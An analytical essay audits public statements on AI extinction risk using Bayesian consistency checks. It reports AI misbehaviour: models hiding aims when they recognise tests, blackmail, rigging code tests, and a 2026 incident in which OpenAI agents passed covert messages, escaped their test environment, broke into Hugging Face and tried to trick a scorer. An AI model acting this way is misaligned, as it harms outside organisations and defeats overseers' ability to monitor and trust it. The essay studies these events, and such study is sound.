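The fullest recent version of the charge is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. It criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI trained by today's methods will have preferences very unlike ours and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough.

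Barnett and colleagues object that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say much the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

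The analogy works only because poisoners are rare. Suppose one coworker in a million is a poisoner, a poisoner is certain to bring food this month, and 5% of ordinary coworkers would. A poisoner is then 20 times as likely as an ordinary coworker to bring food, so being offered cookies raises the chance that the coworker is a poisoner from one in a million to about one in 50,000. That is still low enough that eating them is sensible.

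The disagreement is therefore about the prior. Barnett and colleagues see no specific evidence of hostile aims in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares rely largely on an analogy with evolution, which produced tastes, such as a love of ice cream, that nobody could have predicted from what it selected for. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, while AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. A commenter on their essay objects that AI training makes those adjustments by a simple rule that would fit easily into DNA.

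Yudkowsky and Soares call friendliness weak evidence rather than proof of deception, so they don't make the inquisitors' mistake here. But they also list six kinds of bad behavior that they say their theory predicts, including blackmail by a Claude model, cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". If these cases raise their credence in the theory, good behavior has to lower it, and the theorem can be used to calculate how much.

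### How little good behavior can count

Suppose a worrier is 30% confident that a model has dangerous aims. She thinks a test would reveal misbehavior 50% of the time if the model has such aims and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance of misbehavior is 30% × 50% + 70% × 20%, or 29%. Seeing misbehavior would raise her confidence to 15/29, or 52%, and seeing good behavior would lower it to 15/71, or 21%.

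She then reflects that a dangerous model might recognize the test and behave itself, and she lowers its chance of misbehaving from 50% to 25%. Misbehavior would now take her to 35%, and good behavior would take her to 29%. A clean result has become almost worthless as reassurance. It still can't alarm her, because misbehavior does. If she planned to go to 52% after misbehavior and 35% after good behavior, her expected credence would be

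29% × 52% + 71% × 35% ≈ 40%,

so she should be at 40% already.

A subtler mistake is to combine the 52% from the first calculation with the 29% from the second. A worrier who does this reacts fully to bad results but discounts good ones because the model may have recognized the test. She expects to end up at about 34% or 35%, depending on which chance of misbehavior she uses. The possibility of recognition should have weakened both reactions, since a dangerous model that hides its aims misbehaves less often.

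A large gap between the two reactions can still be consistent if misbehavior is rare. Suppose she expects it 4% of the time from a dangerous model and 1% of the time from a harmless one. A bad result would take her from 30% to 63%, while a clean one would lower her only to 29.4%. Figures like these would justify saying that one scandal outweighs dozens of pleasant conversations. But the small reductions add up, and after 100 independent clean tests she should be at about 2%.

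### When the model recognizes the test

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a writer who signs as S.K. answers the three founders point by point and argues that the leading models are probably aware when someone is testing them. S.K. doesn't say how often models recognize a test, but the worrier's conclusions depend heavily on that rate. The table starts from her 30% and assumes that a dangerous model always behaves well when it recognizes a test and otherwise misbehaves half the time. It also assumes that a harmless model misbehaves 20% of the time, whether or not it recognizes the test.

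| How often a dangerous model recognizes the test | Credence after misbehavior | Credence after good behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52% | 21% |
| 25% | 45% | 25% |
| 50% | 35% | 29% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 18% | 33% |
| Always | 0% | 35% |

At 60%, the test gives her no evidence either way. Above that, good behavior does raise her concern, but misbehavior lowers it, because she thinks a dangerous model would usually have hidden it. A worrier can hold this view consistently, like the second engineer, who expected dangerous models to be careful. But she would then have to become a little less concerned each time a model cheats or lies in a test, and few worriers do.

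Even a reliable recognition rate wouldn't show how much weight clean results deserve, because harmless models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Suppose recognition halves misbehavior in both kinds of model, to 25% and 10%. A bad result would still raise her estimate to 52%, but a clean one would lower it only to 26%, less than half the drop she would see without recognition. The useful comparison is therefore between a model's behavior in tests it recognizes and in tests it doesn't.

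If testers can make that comparison, there are more possible outcomes. Suppose both kinds of model recognize half of all tests and the table's other assumptions hold.

| Result | Overall chance | Credence afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves, test not recognized | 14.5% | 52% |
| Misbehaves, test recognized | 7% | 0% |
| Behaves well, test not recognized | 35.5% | 21% |
| Behaves well, test recognized | 43% | 35% |

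The average is still 30%, so a worrier can say that a clean result made her more worried because the model detected the test. But clean results in tests the model didn't detect have to reassure her, and she needs some way to tell the two kinds of test apart. If she decides after every clean result that the model must have detected the test, she has stopped using the evidence, just like the speaker who reclassifies every incident as minor.

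### Danger that waits

S.K. also argues that today's models couldn't seize power or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying and probably wouldn't. On this view, the 100 clean tests aren't independent, because a model that waits during the first test will wait during all the others.

Suppose the worrier's 30% consists of a 20% credence in clumsy danger, which has a 50% chance of producing the warning sign in any year, and a 10% credence in patient danger, which produces no warning sign until it can win. For simplicity, suppose harmless models never produce the sign. After one quiet year her total falls to 22%, after two to 18%, and after three to 15%. It can never fall below 12.5%, because quiet years are evidence against clumsy danger only. As clumsy danger becomes less likely, her credence in patient danger rises from 10% toward 12.5%.

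This is a consistent reason to stay worried through years of good behavior, but it still implies some decline in concern. Someone who started with both kinds of danger in mind and is no calmer after several quiet years needs another explanation.

A person who believes only in patient danger can stay at 30% forever, because quiet years have a likelihood ratio of 1. Clumsy misbehavior by current models shouldn't change that credence either, unless it is evidence about later models. Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another reply to the essay, accepts that point.

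Unfalsifiability and inconsistency are different faults, though. A theory that predicts nothing about current systems can't violate conservation of expected evidence, whatever those systems do, but their behavior can't support it either. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't treat the theory this way and also cite the six cases as evidence for it.

A commenter on the essay defends the theory on other grounds. Anyone can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, even if current models can't carry out the strategy, and the commenter thinks this is reason enough to worry about more capable models. That is an argument for a high prior, and the theorem doesn't determine what the prior should be.

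### "Almost any specific fact"

Critics who say that everything makes Yudkowsky more worried sometimes have in mind a sentence from his *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The piece is an imagined debate with people who try to use the amount of computation in biology to predict when AI will match human intelligence. One of them estimates that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain and concludes that such AI is a long way off.

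Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that comparing their power use is useless. He thinks that if we knew as much about how they use computation, we would see that comparing their computation is useless too, so we should already distrust that comparison. He adds that he has sometimes changed his mind and then realized he should have foreseen that "learning almost any specific fact would move my opinions in that same direction".

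Yudkowsky was writing about a method of forecasting dates, and he was admitting that his earlier credences had been wrong. The more quotable version of his remark comes from the title of a 2022 LessWrong post defending him, *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"*. The post argues from the theorem that if learning you were in nearly any possible state of the world would raise your credence in a claim, your current credence is too low and you should raise it now, because the prior has to equal the average of all those later credences.

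A commenter on the post gives the example of planning, where people expect some setback to delay a project but still estimate how long it will take as if there will be none.

Another commenter points out that the word "almost" can make the original credence consistent if the rare exceptions would move it much further in the other direction.

An auditor can apply the same check to someone who says that nearly everything she learns about AI makes her more worried. Either some unlikely discovery would greatly reassure her, and she should be able to describe it, or she should raise her credence in the danger now.

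### Errors the two sides share

Carlsmith overheard his worrier in a 2018 conversation about AI systems that develop their own goals. That person would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only purely theoretical arguments for comfort. This fails the second check in reverse, because no test result could lower the person's concern. Being open to reassuring theoretical arguments doesn't fix this, because the theorem applies to each test separately. If a bad result would raise concern, a clean result from the same test has to lower it.

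| Error | When concern falls | When concern rises |
|---|---|---|
| Both results count the same way | A clean test shows that the model is safe, and a bad one shows that testing works | A bad test shows that the model is dangerous, and a clean one shows that it is hiding something |
| Only one result counts | "Everybody knows that models misbehave in tests" | "Of course it behaved, it knew it was a test" |
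| Sorting results afterward | Every incident turns out to be minor | Every clean test turns out to be one the model recognized |
| No definition of the awaited sign | "I'll worry after a real warning shot" | "I'll relax when someone really solves the problem" |

The second and third rows aren't quite symmetrical. There is a better general reason to discount clean results than bad ones, because a dangerous model could gain by looking harmless, while a harmless one would usually gain nothing by looking dangerous. But testers can provoke misbehavior with an artificial scenario. A commenter on the founders' essay complains that skeptics dismiss such demonstrations as toy cases, when researchers built them only to show that the behavior was possible. The complaint is fair if the skeptic claimed that AI could never behave that way, but weaker if the dispute is about how often it would.

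Changing the claim partway through causes trouble here too. Barnett and colleagues argue that all six kinds of bad behavior look human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so they are evidence against "alien drives". If friendly behavior and ordinary bad behavior both count against that claim, only recognizably inhuman behavior could support it. Barnett and colleagues don't describe such behavior. S.K. offers one possible example, the odd fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models have shown.

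S.K. adds that an AI with human drives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. Another commenter makes a similar point about a single superintelligent person with selfish preferences. Evidence that AI is humanlike can therefore lower someone's credence in alien drives without changing their credence in catastrophe.

### What either side has said in advance

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither today's language models nor how easily companies would make them friendly, and explained both only afterward. Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares credit them with predicting that AI would exploit flaws in its instructions. A commenter on the essay answers that researchers had seen this long before. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles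 around its starting point. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive back and forth along one stretch of it. Nearly everyone in the field could have predicted more of the same, so such cases are little evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory over its rivals.

Worriers have sometimes named outcomes that would reassure them, as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study did when researchers asked. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems that automate research turn against their makers. S.K. quotes its forecasters' concession that the story would be more optimistic if the first such systems still reasoned mostly in honest, readable English. That condition is fairly specific, though it has no date. S.K.'s own list is vaguer, and includes learning to align powerful systems by testing weaker ones and finding that alignment transfers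 easily from one system to the next.

One skeptical commenter on the founders' essay put the chance that any single person or AI will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%. Someone with consistent beliefs who starts at 0.001% can give at most a 0.1% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%. The commenter offered to bet on this view and discussed terms with a more worried commenter, who wanted the money first because it would be useless after a catastrophe. Under the terms they discussed, the worried commenter would receive $1,000 and, if nothing had happened by the end of 2034, repay $2,000 plus the growth of global stocks. Such a bet records how confident each side is, but not what either would count as evidence before 2034.

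Barnett and colleagues came closest to an advance statement in November 2025, when they wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which is a precedent for AI attacking an outside organization. By their own standard, Barnett and colleagues should now find further attacks of that kind more plausible. They could add that people break into companies too, so the incident provides no evidence about alien drives. If Yudkowsky and Soares add the break-in to their list, they should likewise say how far their concern would have fallen if 2026 had passed without one.

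## A worked audit of public statements from 2025 and 2026

This audit includes only speakers who made dated statements before and after at least one alarming incident, and before and after at least one reassuring result. If someone has commented only on bad news, we can't tell from the record whether they respond sensibly to good news or ignore it. The largest incident of the period is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The clearest reassuring result is that Anthropic's models misbehaved much less in the company's own tests as 2025 went on.

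The rule excludes several obvious candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the break-in "something to take very seriously", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), but that is one remark about one incident. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger wrote this about two months after the break-in, and a single figure can't show a change. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the OpenAI researcher known as Roon seemed "spooked" by the break-in, but his alarm is weak evidence of his credence.

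Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models were better behaved than he had anticipated. Taking the middle of each range, someone with consistent beliefs who started at 45% could have assigned at most a 59% chance to their estimate ever falling to 6.5%. The fall is large but allowed, and it came six months before the break-in, so it shows only how he responded to good news.

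The four remaining records are those of Anthropic, its researcher Jan Leike, the blogger Liam Robins, and a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Anthropic and the panel qualify only narrowly, for reasons given below.

A verdict of "consistent" means that one reasoner with steady views could have made all the statements, and that the record contains something that moved the reasoner the other way or would have. "Inconsistent" means that the statements conflict on every fair reading. The verdict in all other cases is "cannot be told".

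### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. It intended the agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had been leaving one another messages in a shared internal system since May. One team noticed some of the messages, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp their significance. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. Most of the problems they discussed there were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents looked for the answers on other companies' servers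 and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in total, with about 700 agents taking part in the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concentrates on 7–13 July. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. This gained them nothing, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to pass. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and on 21 July the company confirmed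 that the agents were its own.

In July, OpenAI (2026) described the episode as a "security incident during model evaluation". By 26 August, it was calling it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI knew far more in August than in July, so we would expect its tone to become more serious, and neither statement includes a credence to compare.

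The label "warning shot" still matters for anyone who has promised to worry after a real one, because the developer responsible has now said that one occurred. A skeptic can disagree, but should be able to say what the event lacked that a real warning shot would have.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, and in 2026 it began rating what it calls alignment risk. For Opus 4.6, it published a separate report on "sabotage risk", the risk that the model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The table covers four documents.

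| Date and model | Exact words | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Anthropic on Opus 4.5 | "broadly well-aligned model, with low rates of undesirable behavior" | Starting point, for behavior |
| February 2026, Anthropic on Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | Starting point, for risk |
| 30 June 2026, Anthropic on Sonnet 5 | "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models" | Up |
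| 24 July 2026, Anthropic on Opus 5 | "no new concerning alignment properties" | Level with recent models |

In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes a fuller rating for Opus 5: "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Mythos Preview was a more capable model that Anthropic had announced that spring.

A coder who recorded only the words "very low" would find no change from February to July, but the comparisons in the same sentences show that Anthropic thought the risk had risen. November's "low rates" describes how often a model misbehaved, while February's "very low" describes the danger a model poses, so it would be a mistake to read the change in wording as a fall in concern. If a later card moves from "very low" to "low", Anthropic will have become more concerned, even though "low" sounds reassuring to anyone who hasn't read the earlier cards.

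The first check can't be run on this series because each row concerns a different claim. "Opus 4.6 is dangerous" and "Opus 5 is dangerous" are separate claims, and conservation of expected evidence doesn't restrict how their probabilities compare. A doctor can find each new patient sicker than the last without contradicting herself. The second check doesn't apply either, because it tests for a fall in concern and the ratings show none.

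A critic might instead suspect that Anthropic would have written "very low" whatever its tests found. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, comes close to this. It argues that in places the reassurance "outruns the evidence", because the tests may not measure what they are supposed to, the model may notice it is being tested, and other AI models do much of the judging. The critique doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic also wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that the model was no more advanced than Mythos Preview.

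If the critic is right, the test results have likelihood ratios close to 1, and Anthropic's rating rests mostly on what it believed before testing. That would make the rating less informative, but a company that barely changes its estimate on weak evidence is following Bayes' rule.

Anthropic's best explanation for rising ratings is that a better-behaved model can still be more dangerous if it is also more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues more generally that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

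The Opus 5 card came out three days after OpenAI confirmed its role in the break-in, too soon to treat the card as a considered reaction. Anthropic also had its own incidents to consider. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that, according to METR, the company had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. It is hard to tell from a phrase like "very low, but higher" how much those incidents contributed to the higher ratings.

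The verdict is "cannot be told". Anthropic could settle it by publishing, before it tests its next model, the rating it expects to give and the results that would raise or lower that rating. Outsiders could then see whether the tests could have changed the company's assessment. A probability would be better than a two-word rating, since the same two words now cover every model released since February.

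### A researcher who became more optimistic

Jan Leike leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making models do what people intend. In January 2026 he explained in *Alignment is not solved* why he had become more hopeful.

| Date | Exact words | Concern | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "optimistic" (his account in 2026) | Starting point | None recorded |
| Early 2025 | "pretty nervous" (his account in 2026) | Up | Several companies' models cheated, lied, or were willing to blackmail people |
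| 22 January 2026 | "the most optimistic I've been about alignment" | Down | Newer models did much better in audits |
| After July 2026 | No statement found | Missing | Missing |

In 2025 Leike worried about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Developers were using far more of it, and the first models that resulted misbehaved in ways that some researchers had predicted. One of Anthropic's models tended to rig the tests meant to check its code, and an OpenAI model deceived evaluators at high rates. Leike wrote an internal memo about this that he says "didn't age well".

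The good news came from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. A third model grades the result. On this measure, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved over about six months in 2025. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available.

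He passes the first check easily and also passes the second, because his concern rose after bad results and fell after good ones. But both earlier rows come from his own account, written after everything had turned out well, which weakens the case. The memo would be better evidence than his recollection of it, and Anthropic presumably still has a copy.

If the fall in Leike's concern was undeserved, the most plausible innocent explanation would be selected evidence, since he relied largely on his employer's tests of its own models. He addresses the main worry, which is that models behave well only because they recognize tests. If that were so, making them worse at recognizing tests should expose more misbehavior. Anthropic found and removed some training data that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the resulting model was both less suspicious and better behaved. This is close to the comparison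 between recognized and unrecognized tests that someone with this worry would want. But it covers only one model, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models on this point.

A commenter on the post objects to Leike's hope that AI systems will soon do much of the research on alignment, arguing that closely related models would make the same subtle mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them. If the commenter is right, Leike may be too optimistic, but he wouldn't be inconsistent.

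The verdict is "consistent" up to January 2026. The July break-in should now make him somewhat less optimistic. He had counted OpenAI's progress as good news, rating GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. OpenAI's investigators then found that complicated cheating and unauthorized messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. His memo seems to have been about this kind of problem.

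He could reasonably reply that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release and ran with reduced safeguards, while his audits assess finished products. That reply is incomplete, because agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. He could add that his remaining fear concerns models whose actions people can no longer understand, and that OpenAI was able to reconstruct what happened by reading the agents' written reasoning. These points could justify raising his concern only slightly, but they couldn't justify lowering it further unless something else had reassured him. A sentence from him on how the July events changed his view would bring the record up to date.

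### A writer whose estimate rose fivefold

It is easy to find people who dismissed the break-in, but hard to audit them. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collects some of their replies to him in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. One person called the attack a marketing stunt, another said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions, and a third said the models had merely imitated the hacker stories in their training data.

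Each of these people appears once, under a screen name, so the rule excludes them. If the marketing argument makes a company's admission that its models attacked someone worthless, because the admission impresses investors, then the company's clean safety reports should be worthless for the same reason. A person who dismisses the admission and then becomes less concerned after a clean report has failed the second check. The other two arguments are about why the models attacked. Newton answers that a company whose servers are under attack won't much care, and a claim about harm can be true whatever the explanation.

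The better-known skeptics are hard to audit for a different reason. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, two critics of extinction forecasts repost their 2024 essay and say that today's estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They decline to give a probability of their own, so they have no stated credence that could have risen or fallen.

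The blogger Liam Robins does give numbers. He once took the calmer side in a live debate against a man who put the chance of doom at about 50%. In 2025 he published an article that put his own estimate at 3.38%. By 6 August 2026 it had risen to 17.42%, as he explains in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

| Date | Estimate | Direction | Reasons relevant here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 3.38% | Starting point | AI may become more moral as it becomes more intelligent, though he wasn't sure |
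| 6 August 2026 | 17.42% | Up | He doubts this more, partly because AI systems have hacked third parties |

This is the largest movement in the audit, and it is an increase. A consistent person at 3.38% can give at most a 19% chance to ever reaching 17.42%, so by his own earlier figures Robins should have thought this change fairly unlikely, though that alone doesn't make it a mistake. His odds rose about sixfold, so the year's evidence and rethinking together needed a likelihood ratio of about 6 to justify the change.

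The auditor should separate Robins's reasons, because only some of them are reactions to events. Robins says he has moved toward moral anti-realism, the view that there are no objective moral facts. If there are none, a more intelligent machine can't become good by discovering them. He reached this view through philosophy, so it would have raised his estimate even in a year without incidents. His other reason is that AI systems became more intelligent and still did things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into outside databases and passing one another secret messages. He doesn't name the break-in, but his description fits it. OpenAI's report quotes an agent that called its own attack "arguably unauthorized" and reasoned about whether to continue.

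Since his concern rose, both checks run in reverse, and the question is whether he allowed for anything that would have lowered his estimate. He had been considering the idea that intelligence brings moral improvement, and he still gives it some credence. If smarter systems had behaved better that year, it would have supported the idea and lowered his estimate. This counts as an advance statement of what would reduce his concern, though a vague one, since he set no test for it.

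The year did include some evidence of that kind. Leike's audits and the March post on Windows on Theory both describe models behaving better as they became more capable. If misbehavior by smarter models is evidence against the idea, this improvement must be evidence for it. Robins could fairly reply that an attack on a real company is stronger evidence than a staged test, so the two don't cancel. He calls the evidence from misbehavior "fairly weak", which also suggests that he isn't relying on it too heavily.

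The verdict is "consistent". It would change if he said he gave the audits no weight because companies always report improvements, but still counted each new incident in full. If he said how far the audits lowered his estimate before the other evidence raised it, the verdict would be much firmer.

An auditor should be as willing to check a falling estimate as a rising one, but the arithmetic is less useful for falls. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a drop from 5% to 1%, and a commenter reasonably asked why the listed reasons added up to that. The limit doesn't help answer this, because a consistent person at 5% could assign up to a 96% chance to ever reaching 1%.

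### A panel that answered a different question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. These surveys look well suited to an audit because many panelists answer repeatedly. The critics at AI as Normal Technology distrust extinction forecasts but make an exception for this work, and one of them advises the panel.

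| Survey dates | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale | Experts averaged 7.86, superforecasters 7.50 |
| 20 April–11 May 2026 | The same | Experts averaged 8.06, superforecasters 7.89 |
| 19 May–10 June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Experts put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 |
| After July 2026 | The same catastrophe | No repeat found |

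The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. About 74% of them stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one.

The scale measures how much AI will change the world, for better or worse, so the rising averages don't show rising concern. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

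*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) quotes the catastrophe estimates in the third row. They allow one small test, because the institute also asked the experts what they would expect if AI advanced slowly until 2030, and if it advanced rapidly.

| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
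| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

Both overall estimates lie between those for slow and rapid progress, as they must. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2030 row would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, since 24% × 1% + 76% × 0.08% is about 0.3%. The 2050 row would imply 25%. The close match is partly luck, because the estimates are medians from different people and progress could also be moderate. But the experts as a group have said in advance that fast progress would worry them more and slow progress would worry them less.

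Some of that news has already arrived. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, AI models can complete. The panel predicted the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open and almost eight months of the year remained, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If progress keeps exceeding the panel's predictions, the panel's own answers imply that its estimate of the risk of catastrophe should rise.

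The break-in is harder to score. Some forecasters told the institute they expected alarming events to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so the break-in might reassure them if rules follow. Others may see it as a sign that developers can't control their systems. The panel's median could move either way without any member being inconsistent.

The large survey of AI researchers that Portfolio describes appeared in September 2026, but Portfolio points out that the respondents answered in December 2024. The survey therefore can't fill the gap after July, because its answers can't be a response to anything that happened in 2026. The respondents were gloomier than those in the previous round. About half gave extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at least a 10% chance, and a quarter gave it at least 25%. An auditor who dated the survey by its publication would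 record a sharp reaction to the break-in from people who answered 19 months before it.

The other candidate is the institute's new dashboard. Since September 2026 a group of language models has produced regular forecasts of AI disasters of various sizes, and Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 below 5%. He sees an advantage in forecasting smaller disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people can observe whether they happen and perhaps learn something about the larger ones. In a few years the dashboard may provide the long series of dated forecasts needed for the tests of movement and uncertainty. However, it will show only how those language models revise their estimates, and it began too late to include a forecast from before July.

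The verdict on the panel is "cannot be told". To settle it, the institute would have to ask the same people the catastrophe question again and publish each person's change alongside their earlier prediction of what would follow an incident. Anyone who had expected a warning shot to bring rules, has seen no warning shot, and is calmer anyway would then need to explain why.
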